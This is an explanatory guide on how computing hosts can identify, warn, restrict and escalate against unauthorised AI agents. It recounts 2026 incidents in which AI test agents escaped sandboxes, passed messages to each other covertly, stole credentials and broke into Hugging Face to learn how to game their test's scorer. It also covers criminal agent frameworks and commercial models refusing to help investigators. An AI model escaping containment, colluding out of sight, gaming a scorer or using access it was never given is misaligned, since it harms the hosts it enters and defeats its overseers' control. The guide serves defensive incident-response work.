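# How to respond when an unauthorised AI agent enters a shared computing environment

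## Unauthorised agents and the four steps of a response

An unauthorised AI agent is software that pursues a goal on somebody else's computers without the owner's permission. In 2026 several governments issued warnings about these agents. Some are sent by criminals, some have got out of a laboratory test, and some carry out tasks for a customer on a website whose owner does not want them there. The operator of the computers must decide what to do about an unknown program, often within minutes and usually without knowing who sent it.

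### Agents, hosts and deployers

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers its user, an agent acts on the world, for instance on a flight-booking site. It can also work from a loose instruction ("find me a cheaper supplier"), while conventional software needs every step specified in advance. An agent consists of a language model and scaffolding, which is ordinary software that connects the model to tools such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats with little or no human approval of each step.

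*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint paper by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), gives much the same definition and adds that one system may contain many sub-agents. The paper uses the term "SI agents". Since autumn 2026, US government documents have used "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI, whatever its level of ability.

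One model can run as thousands of separate instances, each with its own user, history and tools, so knowing which model an agent runs on is not enough to establish whom it is acting for. Chan and colleagues point out that these differences may justify treating two instances of the same model differently.

The host is whoever runs the environment that an agent enters, such as a website, a cloud, a company network, or a model hub (a site where people publish and download AI models and datasets). An environment is shared when several parties use it, especially when outsiders can add or run things in it by uploading a file, opening an account or renting a machine. A host that serves outsiders cannot turn them all away, because its business depends on them. Its countermeasures also affect uninvolved users, because taking a cluster of machines offline stops the work of every customer on it.

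There may also be more than one host, since a company's network may run on a cloud provider's machines. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide, advises the company and the provider to agree by contract who may take emergency actions, such as switching off a service immediately. It adds that the provider may notice trouble sooner than any single customer, because it can compare events across all its customers.

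The deployer is whoever launched the agent and can normally stop it (the US agencies say "operator"). The host and deployer are usually different parties, and each holds only part of the record and can't read the other's part. The host's logs show which account logged in, from which address, and which files it opened. The deployer has the instruction that started the agent, the transcript of its run, and the commands the agent gave its tools.

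In October 2026 CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, announced that AI agents under research and evaluation had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations and read confidential records, including personal data. According to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, none of the organisations had noticed. The AI companies found the intrusions in internal reviews and told the agency.

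An agent is unauthorised when it acts in an environment without the host's permission, or beyond the permission the host gave, whatever its deployer intended. The deployer's permission to carry out a task is separate from the host's permission to access the environment, so an agent that kept strictly to its task could still lack the host's permission. CERT-In's complaint, quoted in *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026), was that the agents "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks", which concerns the deployer's permission. Having a working password does not mean an agent has the host's permission either. The agents in India got in with credentials that someone had left exposed in public code repositories and configuration files, and the owners of the data had not invited anyone to use those credentials.

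### Five kinds of arrival

An agent may not identify itself. Suppose a library allows automated visitors to use its online catalogue only if they identify themselves, and what looks like an ordinary browser starts running several searches a second. It might be a scholar's agent compiling a bibliography, or something looking for weaknesses in the site.

A customer's agent on a site that forbids agents is a different problem, because the host knows the customer and wants their business. In another invented case, a passenger asks an assistant to rebook a train ticket, and the assistant uses the passenger's password to log in to a railway site whose terms forbid automated use. Nobody intends harm, and probably none results.

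Other unauthorised agents have strayed from a test. Examples include the Indian cases and the July 2026 intrusion into the model hub Hugging Face, which Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* traces to an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Investigators believe the agent chose Hugging Face because the company might hold information useful for completing the test.

Criminals deliberately use agents to attack computer systems. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns of tools such as ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI, which use language models to automate stages of a cyberattack. By November 2026 the agency had responded to many incidents of this kind in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. It found that attackers were using familiar methods to exploit familiar weaknesses, but they were working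 faster, attacking more targets and could try a wider variety of routes against each one.

Finally, an agent may no longer be under anyone's control. For example, a small firm might set an agent to collect prices from other companies' systems, having paid a year's rent on the machines, and go bankrupt in the second month with the agent still running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes a partly similar case, in which a criminal agent was built to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval but still had operators.

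### What the host can see in the first minutes

An agent's behaviour only partly reveals what kind of agent it is. The visitor to the library and the passenger's assistant stay on pages open to the public, whereas an agent that exploits a software flaw has plainly broken in. But a stray agent from a laboratory and a criminal's tool can leave the same traces when they break in, since both look for exposed keys and unpatched flaws. And an agent that logs in with a stolen password looks much like an assistant that the real customer sent.

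The best evidence on this point is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the same week the company detected the intrusion. By then its staff had used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole operation, entering through a malicious dataset, harvesting credentials and spreading into several internal clusters over a weekend. They did not know which model drove it, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download and run. The disclosure refers to an "attacker" throughout, and the company reported the matter to law enforcement. That was reasonable given the evidence it had, since the agents had worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (temporary, isolated machines), passed their commands through public services, and mixed decoy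 activity with their real activity.

Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion piece on the Indian advisory, argues that stray test agents and criminal campaigns differ in intent and accountability but that the victim suffers unauthorised access from both. The immediate harm to the host may indeed be the same, but the useful response differs. A telephone call to the laboratory running a test agent may end the incident, while a message to a criminal only reveals that the host has noticed the intrusion.

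The host also has little time to respond. Eurasia Review cites a campaign documented by the security firm GreyNoise, in which an attacker gained administrator rights over an American high school's network domain seven minutes after getting in. At most of the victims that GreyNoise identified, the attackers never gained such rights. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems remarks in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. A host that waits until it knows what kind of agent it has may well act too late.

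### Identify, warn, restrict, escalate

Identifying an agent means finding out what it is and who is responsible for it. Knowing who is responsible matters more, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot be held responsible itself. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to licence plates, which tie a car to a driver through a registry. The link need not be public, and the name might be available only to those with a right to know, such as a court. An agent credential, a cryptographic proof of who vouches for the agent, could serve the same purpose for software.

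Warning means telling the agent or its deployer to stop. A host can warn the agent directly because the model reads the output of its commands, including a page that refuses access and gives the reason. Warning the deployer requires contact details, so the host has to identify the deployer first.

Restricting an agent means limiting what it can do. The mildest measures slow its requests down, while stronger ones block its account or disconnect the machine it is using. Containment means cutting an intruder off from further systems, credentials and data while preserving the evidence. Incomplete responses have a poor record. Aryan reports CERT-In's finding that criminals returned, on a larger scale, to victims who had repaired only part of the damage, and that stray test agents rediscovered and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. Blocking one agent therefore does little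 good if other agents can still use the credential it found.

Escalating means bringing in people or bodies with more authority, such as the executive who is allowed to shut down a service, the cloud provider, the police or a national cybersecurity agency. Some escalation is compulsory. Indian organisations, for example, must report a cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it, as NDTV notes.

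The four steps don't have to come in this order. A host can restrict first and identify afterwards, or skip the warning, and much of the disagreement over unauthorised agents is about these choices. Preparation can make the choice less frantic and help avoid delays like Roth's lost hour. CISA advises organisations to prepare by naming the people who may carry out containment measures and by approving and testing those measures in advance.

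### The ordinary cycle of incident response

Security teams already have a routine for intrusions. Nelson and colleagues define an event as anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login. An event becomes a cybersecurity incident when it actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system. A violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy also counts. The acceptable-use provision covers the passenger's assistant if the railway treats its ban on agents as an acceptable-use rule.

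The 2012 edition of the guide drew the response as a circle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Incidents were then fairly rare, and a separate team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 edition spreads the work over six functions of the whole organisation. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation, and include deciding which staff may disconnect or shut down equipment. Detect, Respond and Recover are the response proper. Lessons feed back at every point instead of waiting for the end. ("Identify" in this scheme means that an organisation understands its own risks. It has nothing to do with unmasking a visitor.)

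NIST, NSA and CISA regroup the same work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In the 2025 guide, reporting happens alongside detection, response and recovery rather than as a separate stage.

Three of the four steps fit this routine. Identification begins when the host detects something and continues through the response, restriction is the core of the response, and escalation continues into reporting. Warning has no obvious place, since none of the six functions, as NIST defines them, is about communicating with the intruder. The guide's examples of incidents all begin with an attacker, and asking an attacker to leave is seldom useful.

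NIST has begun to consider how AI changes incident response. The slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, May 2026) list three roles that AI can play in an incident: victim or target, deceiver, and force-multiplier. The deceiver and the force-multiplier each serve either an attacker or a defender. An agent that has strayed from a test serves neither and is hard to place on the list.

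### Source and target

In the October 2026 paper, NIST, NSA and CISA add the missing category, the control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target.

A control incident does not have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movement of physical machinery. But if a stray agent breaks into another company's servers, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, the event is a control incident for the deployer and a cybersecurity incident for the host.

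Much hangs on "uninstructed". The agencies mean that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If a hostile web page contains hidden text that hijacks a customer's assistant (a prompt injection), the agencies count what follows as instructed, and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The host whose site the assistant then attacks is no better off for that. Applied to the five kinds of arrival, the two definitions give roughly this result:

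| Arrival | For the host | For the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that does not say what it is | Cybersecurity incident if it breaks the host's policies | No control incident if it does as told |
| Customer's agent on a site that forbids agents | Breach of acceptable-use policy, usually minor | No control incident: the customer asked for it |
| Agent that has strayed from a test | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
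| Criminal's agent | Cybersecurity incident | No control incident: the criminal asked for it |
| Agent that no one controls | Cybersecurity incident if it intrudes or breaks policy | Unclear, and perhaps no deployer is left to ask |

Of the cases in the table, only an agent that strayed from a test clearly has a deployer with a control incident of its own to investigate. The agencies' ten voluntary practices, as National Law Review summarises them, call for that deployer to notify the parties whose systems its agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. This would give the host the part of the record it lacks. In the first minutes, though, the host does not know which of the cases it is facing.

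There are four main views on how to respond to an unauthorised AI agent. The first is that the host should treat any such agent as an intruder and contain it at once, whoever sent it. The second is that agents should identify themselves, so that hosts can admit those that somebody vouches for and turn away the rest. The third gives the main duty to the deployer, who launched the agent and is normally the one able to stop it. The fourth is that the host should warn first and then restrict the agent gradually, going further only if the agent's conduct gives it reason to.

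## What hosts faced in 2026

Guidance for hosts has to fit the intrusions they have actually faced. The best documented is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, for which the host, the deployer and a team of outside reviewers each published a long account. Readers can use these accounts to compare what the host saw with what the agents were doing. Most other cases are described in only a few sentences, usually by the AI company whose agent intruded.

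### How the agents got out

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gives a model a known software weakness and asks it to build a working attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that the test has 898 tasks. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could still fetch software packages through an internal service, and from 8 July they used flaws in that service to get out.

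Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the best explanation of why agents taking a test attacked a model hub. The three, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying messages and transcripts from the agents' runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but some of these agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the package service, and about 1,200 ended up using it as a message board. Many wanted to trick the program that scored the test. They went to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

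Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, added new protections and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

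### The weekend of 11 July

Reports differ on how long the intrusion lasted. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline published on 27 July, covers about four and a half days. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze, puts the first recorded action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. But The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) puts the agent's time inside Hugging Face at roughly two and a half days.

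The two figures are compatible. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Before then, the agents were mostly preparing elsewhere. They set up a base on a machine that someone else was renting from the cloud company Modal, and they searched the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. The often-quoted total of more than 17,000 actions includes this preparation. About 4,900 of the roughly 17,600 actions took place on 9 and 10 July, according to noze's daily figures.

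Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent found a way to upload a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return private data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the message board, and hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the servers. Late in the evening they used a stolen credential that had administrator rights in several clusters because of an old configuration mistake. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

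The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and copied four private code repositories. They also got into the company's private network and, by noze's account, reached 181 devices there. On 13 July they opened a draft change to Hugging Face's source code, but nobody merged it.

The agents took little of what they could have. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. The agents also read an internal database, but noze reports that network records rule out bulk copying and that the published software was clean. Hugging Face could establish this only afterwards, and on the night of 11 July an intruder with administrator rights might have done almost anything.

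### What raised the alarm

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security alerts, and it credits the discovery to several of those signals occurring together. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and said only that it had detected it earlier that week, which suggests Monday 13 July at the earliest. By then the agents had been inside for about two days.

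According to noze, several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced alerts during the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority and nobody put them together in time. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced, among other improvements, that a serious alert now pages a member of staff within minutes, on any day of the week. Presumably the alerts from that weekend did not reach anyone who could act on them.

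The agents' traffic was also inconspicuous because it went through public services, including datasets on Hugging Face itself. As noze points out, a filter that looks for disreputable addresses does not catch such traffic, because the addresses have excellent reputations.

Hugging Face assumed the intruder was a criminal, or at least someone not bound by any usage policy, until OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

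Even then, the agents' purpose was not fully clear from the logs. Hugging Face concluded that they had come to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, and found that most were more interested in how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's timeline also describes a single agent, while the reviewers counted about 700. Blocking one agent's account would have achieved little, because the others had already received its methods and stolen credentials.

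### What the host cut off, rebuilt and revoked

The security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July. It then fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed them from the affected clusters, and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked the credentials the agents had taken, began replacing others as a precaution, and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. The company also brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

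Hugging Face restricted the agents and escalated the matter, but it could not warn the deployer because it could not identify who that was. Nothing in its disclosure suggests that it tried to warn the agents themselves.

The host's response probably wasn't the main reason the attack died down. By noze's count, recorded actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday, before the host intervened. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by Sunday morning, including those of every central coordinator they could identify. They don't know why so many ended at once. The remaining agents had found little that helped them trick the scorer, and interest in Hugging Face dropped. If the runs had continued, activity would probably have stayed at Saturday's level through Sunday and into Monday.

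### Why commercial models refused to help

After cutting the agents off, Hugging Face had to work out what they had touched. Reviewing 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so its staff turned to leading commercial AI models, which refused to help. The staff had to submit real attack commands and malicious code for analysis, and the providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Fortune also identifies them as Anthropic's.

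The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis did in hours what would normally take days. Running the model in-house also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

The refusal could have had serious consequences. The agents had encoded much of what they stole, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. The investigators found the rest by using GLM-5.2 to reproduce the encoding. A host that stopped at the simple search would have missed most of the credentials it needed to revoke, and in CERT-In's experience in India, agents come back through any credentials that are left.

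Hugging Face advises other hosts to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The company does not argue that providers should drop their safeguards. Relaxing them for investigators would carry its own risks because, as Siddik notes, material that helps defenders may also enable misuse.

### How the deployer became known

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public disclosure and first responded by asking, as a customer, whether any of its own data had been affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this request to 16 July, the day of the disclosure, while OpenAI's technical report dates it to 17 July. The 17 July date is more likely because the technical report came later and is the company's own record.

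Two days later, on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems, which agents were also attacking. At first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders searched an account the agents had been using on an outside storage service, found Hugging Face credentials in it, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Both companies had been investigating the same intrusion, and Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

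OpenAI announced its role on 21 July (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), five days after the host's disclosure and eight days after the last recorded action.

Hugging Face collected useful clues but did not identify the deployer through its own forensic work. The match was possible because Hugging Face had published the incident quickly and kept a record of which credentials the intruder had taken. The timing was also partly luck, because the alert that set off OpenAI's investigation concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI, which OpenAI treats in its report as separate from the chain of events at Hugging Face.

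### Hosts that heard from somebody else

OpenAI found in its review that in July the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read the contents of the other two. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services directly.

The agents' base at Modal belonged to a customer who had left a program open to the internet without a password. The agents broke out of the program and took control of the customer's rented machine, but Modal confirmed that they had not compromised its own platform. It's unclear whether Modal or the customer was better placed to notice the agents. The customer might not have been watching a test program closely, and Modal may have had no reason to inspect what looked like ordinary work.

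The agents also used free public tools, such as text-sharing sites and a service that takes screenshots of web pages. OpenAI found no sign that they had broken into any of these. Although the agents were intruders at Hugging Face, the owner of the screenshot service would have seen only an unidentified visitor using it in an odd way.

Agents had visited Hugging Face itself two months earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts on 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents had been looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they had succeeded. OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face about the activity he had flagged, so the host had presumably missed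 it. Users normally upload files to the site from their accounts, which may have made the activity harder to notice.

Anthropic's evaluations also led to intrusions, and *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares them with OpenAI's cases. Anthropic's models did not have to break out, because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions described an offline simulation. In one case, the made-up target had the same name as a real organisation, and the model treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In another, a model published a malicious package on the Python Package Index, a public code library. Anyone who downloads such a package can be affected, so a case like this may have many victims besides the host.

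Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test sessions. When the company examined sessions the review had left out, it found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed in September. Raftari does not mention any alarm raised by the organisations concerned.

Google's model Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during tests run by the security firm Irregular. These tests, too, had an unintended internet connection. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the other two. Google said that the model stopped each time after getting in, and that the companies had been notified. Google did not announce the incidents at first because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. The hosts would have had little to notice, since a single login with a valid password looks like ordinary use.

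The Indian cases that CERT-In announced in October follow much the same pattern.

| Case | Kind of arrival | Who noticed first | Host's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Strayed from a test by breaking out | The host, after about two days | Cut network access, rebuilt machines, revoked credentials, called in specialists and police |
| Hugging Face, May | Strayed from OpenAI's systems | An outside researcher, months later | None known at the time |
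| Four accounts on outside services, July | Strayed from a test by breaking out | OpenAI, in its review | None reported |
| Modal's customer, July | Strayed from a test by breaking out | Not reported | Modal confirmed that its platform was intact |
| Organisations in Anthropic's four incidents | Strayed from tests, at least three through a mistaken internet connection | Anthropic, in its reviews | None reported |
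| Three companies entered by Gemini, May | Strayed from tests through a mistaken internet connection | Not reported; the companies were told | None reported |
| Indian organisations, announced in October | Strayed from tests | The AI companies, in internal reviews | None before the AI companies came forward |

### What these cases leave out

Most reports come from companies with a stake in them. Siddik treats the factual claims in the Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures as preliminary unless somebody has confirmed them independently. Wijk and colleagues examined OpenAI's transcripts themselves, but OpenAI could redact their findings, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face and OpenAI have also corrected their disclosures. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain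 English*, notes that Hugging Face toned down its wording about the answer keys and that OpenAI added the four outside accounts later. Dubach reasonably regards dated corrections as a good sign.

The cases are also a poor guide to which kinds of agent a host is most likely to meet. Every row of the table concerns agents that strayed from an AI company's own tests or training, because such companies keep transcripts and can search them months later. Criminals don't publish reviews of their operations, but CISA has responded to many incidents involving their agents, and these may well outnumber the incidents involving agents that strayed. A customer's assistant that breaks a site's rules by logging in rarely causes enough trouble for anyone to write a report.

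The main limitation is that the table includes only cases that somebody found and chose to disclose. Only one host in it clearly caught the agents itself, but that doesn't mean hosts usually fail. A host that refuses an agent at the first login has nothing to announce, and may never learn that the visitor was an agent. Undiscovered intrusions are also missing. Without these cases, nobody can calculate how often hosts catch unauthorised agents, or how often a simple refusal makes one leave.

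## First view: treat the agent as an intruder

On the first view, a host that finds an unknown agent in its systems should contain it at once and identify it afterwards, because the host already knows that it did not authorise the agent. An agent with a stolen administrator password can delete customers' files whether a criminal or a careless laboratory launched it, so the host has the same reason to revoke the password.

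Waiting to learn whose agent it is can also take far too long. OpenAI came forward eight days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face, and a host could not sensibly leave an intruder in place for that long. Containing a harmless test agent too soon makes a laboratory lose a test run, but customers may lose their data if the host waits and the agent turns out to belong to an extortion gang. The host can still call the laboratory after containing the agent.

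The argument is strongest when an agent has run its own commands on the host's machines or used a credential that nobody gave it. It hardly applies to the passenger's assistant on the railway site, which has the passenger's own password and does only what the passenger could do. The railway can end the session and has nothing further to contain.

### Familiar methods at greater speed

The technical case rests largely on CISA's alert of 30 November 2026. If CISA is right that agentic offensive frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the methods, hosts can rely on measures they already know. CISA lists patching software promptly, using phishing-resistant logins, giving accounts as few permissions as possible, and dividing networks into segments. It also asks hosts to watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. CISA was writing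 about hostile groups and doesn't discuss agents that strayed from a test, but a host can take all these measures without knowing who sent the agent.

The alert contains no figures, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes that CISA did not say how many incidents it had handled. Anthropic offers some independent support, having compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and found that every one fitted an existing category. But the catalogue has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack by itself and changes its plan halfway through, which Anthropic thinks distinguishes the most dangerous attackers.

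ARTEX, the best known of the frameworks, works this way. In *ARTEX explained*, Shivam describes how an operator enters a target and an objective, and the framework splits the objective into tasks for specialised agents. These agents use ordinary security tools and choose each step based on the results of the last. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* adds that ARTEX retries when something blocks it and moves through a network along several paths at once. A host that blocks a familiar technique may therefore have closed only one of several paths.

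The FBI warned on 13 November about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the tool's noisy traffic may well set off alerts, but defenders have little time to coordinate a response. The security company Elastic found that attackers first used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk. Few organisations could identify who deployed an agent that quickly.

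Help Net Security summarises advice from other agencies. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends regular penetration tests, in which the host hires someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Its Irish counterpart recommends limiting account creation, using tools that detect bots, watching for automated reconnaissance, and using deception. The FBI's list, in NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, includes limiting how often anyone may call a business's programming interfaces and searching for exposed secrets. All of these measures apply to a stray agent as much as to one run by a criminal.

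### Isolating machines and revoking access

Containment usually begins with isolation, in which the host disconnects an affected machine from the network but leaves it switched on. The model that chooses the agent's commands normally runs elsewhere, since ARTEX and similar tools connect to an outside provider's model. Isolation therefore prevents the model from acting through that machine but does not stop the model itself.

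Responders chasing one human intruder can disconnect machines one at a time. This works badly against many short-lived processes, because one may finish its task before anyone looks at it, while others continue elsewhere. The host has to isolate whole groups of machines at once, such as all those that run the same service or accept the same stolen credential.

The host's own tools may not work well under these conditions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a briefing on 25 November after an emergency session with more than 800 security chiefs, responders and researchers. Some of them had already been attacked by agents. Fastly says the briefing describes small teams of agents that strike several sites and regions almost at once, and warns that logging and response software can slow down or fail under the load. Fastly sells protection against such surges, but its advice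 to test the tools under load beforehand costs little to follow. The Alliance also found that many response teams expect to handle one incident at a time.

Isolating whole groups of machines hurts legitimate users. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Zurier (2026) quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, who imagines an employee of a small water utility getting an alert at 2 a.m. and having to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. In the same article, Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens replies that organisations should decide in advance who has the authority to act.

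Eichenbaum's advice covers who decides, but the utility also needs to know what it can safely switch off. This requires a tested list of the machines the pumps depend on, and a network divided finely enough that isolating the billing system leaves the pumps running. A cloud company has a harder problem, because an innocent customer may be using the machine it needs to isolate. Supporters of the first view have to accept some of this harm, and how much is reasonable depends on how sure the host is.

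Next, the host revokes credentials and live sessions. It must do both, because a website gives each user a session token at login, and on many systems an intruder who has copied that token can keep using it after the password changes.

When many agents work together, the host should assume that all of them have whatever any one of them stole. Drawing on a debrief by the host in the July intrusion, SANS, a company that sells security training, advises organisations to be able to replace every credential, including those used by machines, and to time themselves doing it. Machine credentials are easy to forget because no employee types them in. The host should replace the most powerful credentials first, because an agent with administrator rights can often issue itself new ones.

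Delay can be expensive. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that attackers with leaked credentials made millions of calls to a victim's AI models in about 24 hours, until somebody revoked the credentials. In similar cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day.

Some hosts will want software to revoke credentials automatically. The security company Recorded Future argues that AI can safely close a harmless alert on its own, but that a person should control the revocation of production credentials because live services depend on them. That is hard to reconcile with Elastic's eight minutes. A reasonable compromise is to let software end a single suspicious session or suspend one account, since a person can quickly reverse either action, and to keep someone on call for anything that would stop a service.

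### Outbound routes and evidence

An intruder can do little on an isolated machine, but the host can't isolate every machine. On those that stay connected, the host closes the routes an agent uses to receive commands and send out data. The traditional method is to find and block the address the attacker sends commands from.

This method fails when the commands come through public services, as they did at Hugging Face, or when there is no central address. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* analyses malware that the company caught in a decoy AI server. The infected machines passed traffic among themselves, so defenders had no single address to block. A host can get round the problem by letting machines contact only destinations on an approved list. Outgoing traffic deserves close attention because, according to CISA, the frameworks may contact outside services both while they exploit a flaw and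 while they remove data.

A list of approved destinations is easy to impose on a database server, which has few reasons to contact the internet. It's much harder to impose on machines that customers rent, because the host doesn't know what the customers' programs need. In that case, the host may have to limit the list to its own internal machines and monitor the rest.

The host should preserve evidence throughout, although this can slow its response. According to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese report on the FBI's warning, the bureau advises organisations to preserve login records and technical evidence without delaying urgent containment, and to revoke the credentials once they have secured the evidence. Spending an hour copying disks before revoking anything would go against this advice, because the agent could use the credentials throughout that hour.

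A host can avoid most of the conflict by continuously sending its logs to a separate, protected system, as CISA advises. The record of a login is then safe before anyone revokes the account, and an agent with administrator rights on one machine can't erase it.

Short-lived processes make other evidence harder to keep. The malware Akamai described sat in a part of the machine's memory that looks like a disk, and the installer deleted the file after starting it. Switching the machine off would have destroyed what was left. This is why isolation should leave the power on, and why CISA asks teams to practise copying a machine's memory. The amount of material is also a problem, so SANS suggests checking in advance how long a team would need to turn a weekend's worth of commands into a single timeline it would be confident in.

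### Other footholds, rebuilding and reopening

An intruder often leaves itself a second way in, such as a new account, a scheduled task or a web shell (a small script on a web server that runs whatever commands a visitor sends it). The malware Akamai described added a task that checked every 15 minutes whether the malware was still running and restarted it if not. A host that only killed the process would have stopped the malware for at most 15 minutes.

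Agents that explore in parallel can leave such footholds in several places, with no single trail connecting them. The host therefore has to search every system that the stolen credentials could open, not only those where it saw activity. There may also be more than one intruder. Google found an attacker's server with scripts for planting web shells and for removing those of rival attackers, which suggests that several groups sometimes compromise the same victim. The search may have to extend to business partners, since ARTEX is good at exploiting neglected systems such as supplier portals. After attackers compromised customers of a ConnectWise backup service, they tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 other organisations.

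Rebuilding a suspect machine may be quicker than searching it. If a company keeps its machines' configuration as code, it can delete the machine and create a clean one in minutes. SANS argues that against an automated attacker, rebuilding sometimes has to replace investigating, and reports that the host in the July intrusion rebuilt about a third of its environment. But the company has to make sure the new machine is clean, and it can't recreate its customers' data from code, so it still has to check whether anyone altered the data.

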